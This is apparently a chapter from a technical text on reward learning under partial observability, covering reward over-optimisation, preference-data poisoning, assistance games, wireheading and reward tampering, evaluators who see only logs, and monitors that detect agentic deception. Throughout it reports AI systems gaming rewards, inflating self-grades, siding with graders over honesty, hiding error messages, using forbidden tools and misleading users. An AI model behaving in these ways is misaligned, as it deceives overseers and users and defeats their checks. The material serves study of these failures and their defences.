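In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller proxy models to imitate it. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, sometimes during the first pass through the training data.

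Policies can exploit quite trivial features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an extreme case from legal reasoning, in which a proxy rewarded surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. This proxy was much cruder than a reward model fitted to people's judgements, so the total lack of improvement is not typical.

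Developers usually edit a reward model to close a gap between proxy and gold reward, and learn whether the edit worked only after an expensive training run. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied policies whose responses each contained about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers. The gap, which the paper calls *rent*, was about 0.7 standard deviations for these policies.

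Wang and colleagues showed that a cheap calculation can predict much of the result. If an edit changes the reward of a response by $\Delta r$, the amount of a feature $f$ in the policy's responses should change by

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big]$$

The covariance is over different responses to the same prompt $x$, and $\kappa$ is a constant fitted to the results. The policy produces more of a feature if the responses that contain it are the ones that gained reward, even if the developer meant to reward something else. The researchers made known changes to copies of the reward model and fixed their forecasts before 54 training runs. The forecasts correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which they were consistent, and explained 82% of the size of the policy's response after 200 steps. A forecast based on a list of the features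 whose rewards had changed explained only 50%, mainly because it missed changes in length.

Over the first 30 steps, forecasts of the rent ranked the edits almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.94), but by step 200 the order of the planted edits had reversed. Three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order. In two groups of runs, the policy exploited a loophole that the edit had created, and 48% and 30% of responses ran to the length limit. The forecast uses samples from the policy before the edit, which contain little evidence about the responses the policy will produce later. The "gold" scores came from stronger reward models, not people, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

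A penalty on distance from the starting model limits the damage but doesn't remove the cause. When Wang and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the policy settled in a different place, but its first response to an edit stayed the same. Another remedy, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists among the practical options, is to train several reward models and trust a response less when they disagree. This doesn't help when all the models learned the same mistake from the same data. Planning for the worst plausible reward can make a policy too cautious, as it can in robust POMDPs with wide uncertainty sets. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard worst-case method was so cautious that its best gold score was below that of ordinary training.

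### Poisoned feedback

People who want to change an assistant's behaviour may also deliberately give false feedback. Unlike forged observations, this feedback arrives before deployment, and one successful attack affects every user. A detector that monitors the deployed assistant's observations won't find the attack, because those observations are genuine.

A small amount of poisoned preference data can be enough to corrupt a language model. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the data planted a hidden harmful behaviour. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), poisoned preferences can make models less helpful and less truthful, and larger models are not inherently more resistant, since they often generalise the poisoned behaviour more strongly.

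The voicemail figures suggest why a small share of false answers can matter. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the designers would learn a penalty of 5 instead of 20 for a lost message if 38% of answers, instead of 73%, preferred an unwanted message to a lost one. About 35 in every 100 of these comparisons would need false answers. But if only one comparison in a hundred is about lost messages, those false answers make up 0.35% of the data, and the average fit would barely change.

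An attacker still faces obstacles, since feedback consists of choices, not numbers, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that the effect of feedback on the final policy is indirect and hard to predict. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many false comparisons an attacker needs to impose a chosen policy, both when the developer fits a reward model and when the developer trains the policy directly on comparisons. Defenders mostly filter out suspicious comparisons, using rules of thumb or disagreement among several models, but these filters may also discard honest minority views.

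### Keeping the reward uncertain

All these methods give the planner a single reward function. A designer can instead keep several candidates and a probability for each. Suppose the voicemail designers think the right penalty is probably −5 but see a 5% chance that it is −20. Milli and Dragan (2019) note in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that if the system will learn nothing more about the penalty, its best option is to act on the average reward, here −5.75. This small change makes it worthwhile to ask again after a first "delete", and the best policy becomes the familiar one with up to three questions.

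| Assumed penalty for a wrong deletion | Best policy | Average if the penalty is 20 | Average if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain | Ask once and obey | −0.825 | +1.125 |
| 5, with a 5% chance of 20 | Ask up to three questions | +0.37 | +1.07 |
| 20 for certain | Ask while the belief is between 0.14 and 0.75 | +0.55 | +1.02 |

With a little doubt, the system loses 0.05 points per message if the designers were right about the penalty and saves 1.2 if they were wrong. This protection requires the true penalty to be among the candidates, with a probability of at least about 4%. Below that, the system would ask once and obey, as before.

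In an *assistance game*, the assistant learns the reward from the person while they work together. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented it in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. Only the person knows $\theta$, which describes the goal. The person's actions can therefore both advance the goal and inform the assistant about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a person may do best to accept a lower immediate reward to be more informative.

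If the person's policy $\pi_H$ is fixed, the game reduces to a POMDP for the assistant. The hidden part of the state is $\theta$, and the person's actions serve as observations of it:

$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

The model of the person serves as the observation function, much like the user model in a dialogue system. The assistant has a reason to ask, wait or hedge when it is unsure, and no reason to seek approval for work that misses the goal, because its reward depends on $\theta$ and not on the person's ratings. But assistance games are hard to solve because they require planning in a POMDP, and for years researchers could solve only tiny ones.

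### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a much larger assistance game. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. The grid has 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 if it takes it further away. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

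Standard reinforcement learning failed here because an untrained assistant mostly places wrong blocks, so it learns from its rewards mainly to do nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues separated predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network with memory estimates what block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A tree search, similar to POMCP, uses these estimates to compare actions, and the network then learns from the search. They tested the assistants with simulated builders on houses not used in training.

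| Simulated builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitates people | Standard reinforcement learning, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitates people | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitates people and plans | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates people and plans | Trained to copy an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
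| Imitates people and plans | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a test with real people, participants built the same house alone and with three helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1, an assistant trained to copy an expert 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

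Laidlaw and colleagues judged RLHF too hard to apply to this task and compared against only its first stage, so the study doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF. They had the two things an assistance game needs, a collection of realistic goals and an exact way to score progress towards each. For chat assistants, they suggest using written task descriptions as goals and a second language model as the judge. That judge would also be an imperfect evaluator, and training against it could produce the same kind of over-optimisation.

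The other requirement is a model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of people building houses, based partly on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and worked too fast, finishing 99–100% of a house in ten minutes when people finished 80%. Models that only imitated people were too slow, finishing 30–41%. Models that combined imitation with planning came closest, and the best of them finished 75%. The results with real people suggest that this model was good enough for building houses. It is harder to model what people want from a general assistant using a few hours of recordings.

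### People who teach by acting

Most models assume the person acts as if nobody were watching. But someone who knows an assistant is learning may choose actions that make the goal clearer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) shows what a robot can gain by expecting this.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. One possible target has both remaining blocks at the side. The other has one at the side and one on top, added in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives that target a probability of 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. Someone with that target would always do this, while someone with the other target would do it half the time, so Bayes' rule raises the probability only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 ×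 0.5), or one third. The other target is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape.

The person can't prevent this, because placing a block on top would only convince the robot that the other target is the right one. No matter how rational the robot assumes the person is, the probability can't rise above $2b/(1+b)$, where $b$ is its starting value. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. Whenever $b$ is below one third, the robot builds the wrong shape.

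Their robot reasons one step further. If a person wants a block on top and thinks about how a simple robot would respond, they should place that block first because it removes all doubt. A block at the side must then mean the other target. The robot becomes certain after one action and chooses correctly from any starting belief. Computing this response takes about as long as planning with a known goal, because the uncertainty actually disappears after one step, whereas QMDP only assumes that it does. This works in games where each goal has its own signalling action and the signal loses no reward. The voicemail system doesn't meet these conditions, because each question loses a point and the recogniser may garble the answer.

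Milli and Dragan had raised the main objection seven years earlier. A robot that reads actions as deliberate signals will misread people who aren't sending any. They proved that, in any game with a shared reward, such a robot paired with a person who simply pursues the goal does no better than any other pairing of the two kinds of robot and person. The block example agrees, with a starting probability of 0.2 and perfectly consistent people:

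| | People who signal | People who just build |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that takes actions at face value | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot that reads actions as signals | 2.0 | 1.2 |

In this example, the robot that looks for signals is the better choice only if more than half of the people send them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate. They have a point, because a person who wants both blocks at the side can get that shape only from their robot. But people who don't know that a block at the side has a special meaning are worse off with that robot.

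Data from real people favour the simpler robot. Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people moving through small grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Half were told that a learner would watch them. The robot had to work out which colours were safe, out of eight possible combinations. The signal-reading robot did worse with people who weren't teaching, as the theory predicts. It also did slightly worse with people who were teaching, even though it used a leading model of human teaching fitted to the same data, but this difference was not statistically significant. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. Milli and Dragan also found that a model that predicts people's actions more accurately can still lead the robot to worse guesses about what they want.

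## Rewards computed from what an evaluator or sensor sees

The voicemail system never observes its reward, so its designers might give it a reward they can measure. Suppose a save or a delete earns 5 points if no complaint follows and loses 10 if one does, and each question still loses 1. Users complain when they find an unwanted message in the mailbox but never notice that a message is missing.

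This is an *observation-based reward*, which depends on what a sensor or evaluator sees and not on the true state. It matches the true reward except when a message is wrongly deleted, where the measured reward is +5 and the true reward is −20. The best policy under the measured reward is to delete every message immediately. This policy earns a measured reward of 5 per message, but its true average reward is 0.65 × (−20) + 0.35 × 5, or −11.25. With a discount factor of 0.95, its true total is −225, while its measured total is 100, the same as for a system that handles every message correctly without asking.

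The best policy for the true reward earns +0.55 per message, and its measured reward would be only about +1.3 because it rarely deletes without asking. A better recogniser wouldn't help, since deleting gets a measured reward of 5 whatever the system believes. The problem arises without any forgery because the system's own action determines whether evidence of a mistake can reach the reward.

### The delusion box

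Ring and Orseau imagined the extreme case in 2011. An agent builds a *delusion box* around itself and its reward function, and so controls everything that the reward function receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a POMDP with modifiable reward inputs. The reward function sees an observation

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t)$$

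where $S_t$ is the true state and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the state produces the observation. The designer expects $\Theta^O_t$ to vary a little, for example when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers with the reward input if it pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the range the designer intended.

In one example, an agent on a grid earns a point for each diamond it sees in a goal area and loses one for each rock. It can push a real diamond into that area. It can also visit a tile that sticks a picture of a diamond onto its camera, repeat this until pictures cover its whole view, and then walk to the goal. The second plan earns the most observed reward.

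Everitt and colleagues separate tampering from gaming, where an agent reaches states that the reward function overrates but doesn't interfere with the sensor. The voicemail system that deletes everything is closer to gaming, because it doesn't interfere with complaints. Blocking the complaint line would be tampering, and it would let the system save every message and receive a measured reward of 5 points each time.

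They also point out that an agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate if it needs them for planning. That reason disappears when the reward comes from a separate sensor. The voicemail system chooses its actions from the recogniser's output, while its reward depends on complaints, so it can silence complaints without losing information it needs for planning.

### When manipulation beats every honest action

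Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a result about such agents. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. They assume that observed rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that in every state the agent can take an action $a_w$ with an expected observed reward of 1. They also assume that every *task action*, meaning one that affects observations only by changing the state, has an expected observed reward of at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$.

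An agent that always takes $a_w$ collects $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can collect more. An agent that starts with a task action $a$ gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the next step on. The second agent can't make up later for what it loses in the first step, so the two action values differ by at least that loss:

$$Q(s,a_w) - Q(s,a) \;\ge\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} \;>\; 0$$

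The optimal policy therefore manipulates in every state, whatever the discount factor.

Deleting plays the role of $a_w$ in the voicemail system, but the second assumption fails there, because saving a message the user wants to keep also gives the maximum measured reward of 5. The conclusion still holds because the agent cannot observe what the user wants. If the agent believes with probability $b$ that the user wants to keep the message, the average measured reward for saving is $15b - 10$, which is $15(1-b)$ less than for deleting. With a noisy recogniser $b$ never reaches 1, so saving always has the lower average.

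The assumption that matters most in practice is that manipulation stays available and has no consequences. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step, manipulation earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.95. An inspector ends the run, with no further reward, if it discovers manipulation. Honest work is then worth 10. Manipulation is worth 20 if the inspector never notices, but less than 10 if the inspector catches more than 1 in 19 manipulated steps. A moderately good inspector is therefore enough to make honest work the better choice here, provided the agent can't manipulate the inspector too.

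The result also concerns optimal policies, and training may never find the manipulating action. Africa and Ting tested whether it does in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three reward schemes:

- In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer.
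- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With the external reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can learn a task while exploiting the grade.

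The figure for summaries overstates the effect, because grades in the honest condition were already about 0.55 above accuracy, although inflating them earned nothing. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference text, so even a decent summary can score low and make an ordinary grade look inflated. The difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is a better estimate of the reward's effect. Low accuracy is also unsurprising under self-grading, because the reward did not depend on answer quality. Both models are small, and writing down a high grade is about the easiest manipulation possible.

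### Training that favours the grader

A model trained on many different tasks could learn a general habit of working out what its grader rewards, because no single trick works on all of them. This habit is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

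Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. If each copy then does what its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader. The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt, because models often recognise that as a test. They included a second party with the opposite preference because a model told only that the grader rewards a certain coding style might assume that users like it too.

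They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to complete a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader said to reward task completion | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

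The late checkpoint could be very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it thought would earn reward. Across 14 coding evaluations involving harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, though this trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Its preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less.

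Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests. Invented documents may still change more than the intended belief. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model keep its promise more often than before, probably because they mentioned honesty so much. This effect changes the individual rates more than the gap between them, which grew from 16 points to 78.

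### Rewarding the history or the belief

For sensors that an agent can influence, Everitt and colleagues consider a *history-based* reward, which depends on everything the agent has done and observed, not just the latest observation. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function can reward the agent only as long as it follows that policy. In the diamond example, it would reward one step up, one step to the right, and then stopping. This proves that a suitable reward exists, but constructing it this way requires already knowing the right policy, which the designer could then program directly.

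A *belief-based* reward, which Hibbard proposed in 2012, depends on what the agent believes about the true state. The voicemail system assigns probability 0.65 to the user wanting the first message, so deleting it immediately earns its true average value, −11.25, whether or not anyone complains. POMDP planners have long used this average reward, $r(b,a)$.

Belief-based rewards require an accurate belief. With users who say "don't delete it", for example, an inaccurate belief would lead to a reward for a deletion that loses points on average. The reward function must also interpret the belief correctly. One version of a learned model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees such a change may try to prevent updates to its own model. Everitt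 and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its current model will stay in use. Their result assumes that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

A POMDP also needs a reward for each state. When designers learn these rewards from human evaluators, the rewards depend on what the evaluators see, so the evaluators act as the sensor.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

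The previous section described how comparisons determine everything a planner needs if the evaluator sees the whole course of events. Lang and colleagues study what happens otherwise. The policy sees the true states $\vec s$ and the evaluator sees only observations $\vec O(\vec s)$, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief $B$ about what happened and prefers the log with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF ignores this and treats the choices as if they were about the true events. With unlimited comparisons, it learns the return

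$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B\big(\vec s' \mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s')$$

where $G$ is the true return. The trained policy then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good its behaviour looks.

In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which always succeeds, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Stopping after the driver gives a return of 1. A successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11, and a failed one brings it to −4. The assistant can also suppress the error messages when it installs CUDA, which lowers the return by another point if the installation fails. If the log shows only the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. The table gives the average true return and the return as it appears to the evaluator, for two combinations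 of the chance that CUDA installs successfully and the evaluator's suspicion that such a log hides a failure.

| After installing the driver | True return (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | How it looks | True return (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

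When installing CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the assistant should attempt it and leave any errors visible, but RLHF trains it to hide them. The evaluator sees a hidden failure as an average of stopping and failing, which is better than an open failure unless the evaluator's suspicion is above five sixths. When the chance is 10%, the assistant should stop. But a suspicious evaluator thinks the short log from stopping is probably a cover-up, so RLHF trains the assistant to attempt the installation anyway, with errors visible.

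Lang and colleagues name these two failures and define them in terms that do not require intent. Let $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ be the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates a policy's returns. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does and has a higher $\bar E^+$. It shows *overjustification* if it is truly worse than the best policy and has a lower $\bar E^-$, so it gives up real value to avoid a bad impression.

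Their theorem covers observations that are a fixed function of the state. If the policies that RLHF prefers and the truly best policies don't overlap, every policy that RLHF prefers shows at least one of the two failures. The proof rests on an identity:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

The RLHF policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy but a lower true value $J$, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. In the table, hiding errors looks 1 point better than installing openly but is actually 0.5 points worse, and this 1.5-point gap is all overestimation. The attempt that is likely to fail looks 1.9 points better than stopping but is actually 3.5 points worse, and this 5.4-point gap equals the underestimation it avoids.

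The harm comes from what the evaluator wrongly assumes about the policy. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly could calculate its average return, and so would give correct feedback without seeing anything. This is not a practical remedy, because real evaluators compare outputs from a policy that keeps changing during training.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

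Designers who know how the evaluator's beliefs arise can build those beliefs into reward learning. The learner then looks for returns that would explain the evaluator's choices given what the evaluator thought had happened, rather than what did happen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistake could credit the approval to holding the ball.

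Lang and colleagues work out what such a learner can recover. Write $\mathbf{B}$ for the matrix that turns returns into the evaluator's expected returns for each observation. Two return functions produce the same choices exactly when they differ by a constant plus an element of

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \,\cap\, \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

The set $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every change to the return function that averages to zero under all of the evaluator's beliefs, and $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ contains the return functions that some reward function could produce. Their intersection is called the *ambiguity*, and it can be dangerous. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks both are equally likely,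 rewards of 20 for success with suppressed errors and 0 for success without suppression fit the choices as well as the true rewards of 10 and 10. An assistant trained on the first pair would hide its errors even though the designers had modelled the evaluator correctly.

They tested the repair on a simulated evaluator with known beliefs, in four cases. Standard RLHF failed in all four. With the beliefs built in, the learner found the best policy in three. It failed in the 50% CUDA case in the table, where ambiguity remained. Ambiguity also remained in the 10% case, and they attribute the success there to luck. The other two cases used a Python installation in which silence could mean success. With an evaluator who trusted silence, standard RLHF taught the assistant to skip the optional part of the job, which looked worth 5.5 but was worth 1. With an evaluator who distrusted silence, it taught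 the assistant to print a long log that the user didn't want. The repair corrected both errors, which the theory guarantees because these two cases have no ambiguity.

Designers will know an evaluator's beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in $\mathbf{B}$ causes an error in the learned return of at most a constant times the size of that error. The constant grows as the beliefs come closer to leaving an ambiguity, so the result is reassuring only for evaluators whose beliefs clearly distinguish the outcomes that matter.

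The repair fails for the voicemail users if silence after a deletion always makes them believe that the deletion was right. They then give no weight to lost messages when they rate the system, so no model of their beliefs can recover the 20-point penalty from their ratings.

Lang and Forré propose a way to remove this ambiguity. Because people don't hold probabilities over whole sequences of events, Lang and Forré model a belief as a list of features, such as "a wanted message is gone", each with a strength. The return is the sum of each feature's strength times its value. The ambiguity disappears if different observations produce beliefs varied enough to span all the combinations of features that can occur. These observations need not come from the deployed system, so the voicemail designers could show users invented cases in which a wanted message has plainly disappeared. Lang and Forré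 also show that the designers' model of the evaluator need not be exact, provided that a linear map can convert its features into the evaluator's. They suggest looking for such features inside large pretrained models, but their work is only theoretical so far.

The learner's own beliefs are another source of error when it can't see the true states either. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound the error in a reward learned from comparisons when the learner reconstructs the hidden states with an imperfect POMDP. One part of their bound shrinks as people supply more comparisons. Another depends on how wrong the POMDP is, and more comparisons don't reduce it. They also assume that the hidden state changes randomly enough for old errors to fade. With $\kappa_P$ for the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions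 from any two states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ for the same overlap between observation distributions, the condition is

$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

Asking a voicemail user a question doesn't change what the user wants, so $\kappa_P$ is 0. The recogniser's distributions overlap by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which makes the left side of the condition 2.5. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to this system or to any other assistant whose user has a fixed goal.

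### Letting someone see more

Designers can also reduce how much the evaluator misses. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few well-informed evaluations that take more effort with many that take less. Suppose the voicemail system's designers pick one deletion in ten at random, show the user the message in the phone app, and ask whether deleting it was right. If it was wrong, they subtract 245 points instead of 20. At belief $b$, the measured reward for a deletion then averages $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (5 - 250b) = 5 - 25b$, which is the true expected reward. Each check also subtracts 5 points for interrupting the user, an average of 0.5 points per deletion. The method works only if the system can't predict which deletions the designers will check.

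Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related fix on language models in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They argue that modelling the evaluator's beliefs is impractical for open-ended text because someone must specify those beliefs by hand. Instead, they use a second language model, the monitor, to read the agent's complete record and report any deception it finds, with evidence. A third model, the verifier, checks whether the evidence is in the record and supports the accusation. The monitor gains reward for confirmed accusations, which reduce the agent's reward, and loses reward for false ones. The monitor and the agent train together.

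Honest behaviour is provably the only equilibrium if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty exceeds what an agent gains from the evaluator's errors. If the verifier is imperfect, its error must also stay below half the reward for a correct accusation. In a test of three verifiers, the error was 18%, 40% and 49% of that reward, so all three met this condition, the weakest by one percentage point.

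The experiments covered role-play and two tasks with forbidden tools that make the work easier. In the role-play, a user questions an agent that has a secret aim or has made a mistake. The table gives results as percentages for agents built on Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Role-play: deceptive answers | Web search: solved without the forbidden tool | Web search: used the forbidden tool | Online shop: solved without the forbidden tools |
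|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 33.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Task reward only | 30.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Monitor that doesn't learn | 96.6 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 80.5 |
| Monitor that learns | 7.2 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 85.9 |
| Smaller monitor that learns | 5.6 | 47.8 | 0.0 | 85.2 |

The web-search results are the clearest. Rewarding only the answer taught the agent to use the forbidden tool every time. The learning monitor removed this behaviour, and success without the tool rose. The role-play figures are noisier, with a reported spread of about 18 points either side of the 7.2. A language model judged which answers were deceptive and agreed with people on 93.3% of a sample of 480.

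This method needs a complete record of the relevant facts. A log of tool calls shows whether an agent used a forbidden tool, but the full record of a voicemail dialogue doesn't include what the user wanted. A monitor with access to all the system's outputs couldn't detect that the system had deleted a message the user wanted to keep.

### When hiding information helps the user

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a well-designed assistant would ever hide anything from its user, in games where the assistant and the person may each see only part of the state. The paper defines an action as *observation-interfering* if another action has the same effect on the state and the reward but gives the person more information.

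In the CUDA example, an assistant that shares the user's reward has no incentive to hide failures. Suppose logging is off, an installation succeeds half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, the user does best by not running the experiment, which earns 0. With a log, the user can run it only when CUDA is installed, which earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging back on and reveals its failures, because its reward depends on the outcome and not on how the log looks.

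But interference can also be optimal. In another example, a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the user's other software. If the assistant can affect only the list, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions. This takes information out of the list, but a user who knows the assistant's rule learns which versions are compatible.

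Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, taking into account what the person can infer from knowing the policy. They prove that some optimal pair of policies never interferes in this sense. An assistant also does not need to take interfering actions if it has no private information or can tell the person everything it knows without losing reward. These results assume that the person also acts optimally.

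If a person simply picks what looks best at each moment, the assistant has a different reason to interfere, which is to learn the person's preferences. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers that differ only in the make of their processors, and the assistant will later choose between one built for graphics work and one that isn't. The assistant can misdescribe the present options as that later choice and see which one the user picks. The user may get a slightly worse machine now and a much better one later, but the assistant has given them false information without their consent. If the two can communicate freely, the assistant can instead ask whether the user wants a computer built for graphics work.

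Human error is another reason. Suppose a user must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. The user follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, so they make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, the user picks it 98% of the time, and the expected reward is 3.93. With the manual, the user picks the better setting only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and the expected reward falls to 3.86.

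The advantage is small, and it depends on the Boltzmann model accurately describing how people err. Free communication is also an idealisation. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send messages, because reading takes time and people may misunderstand.
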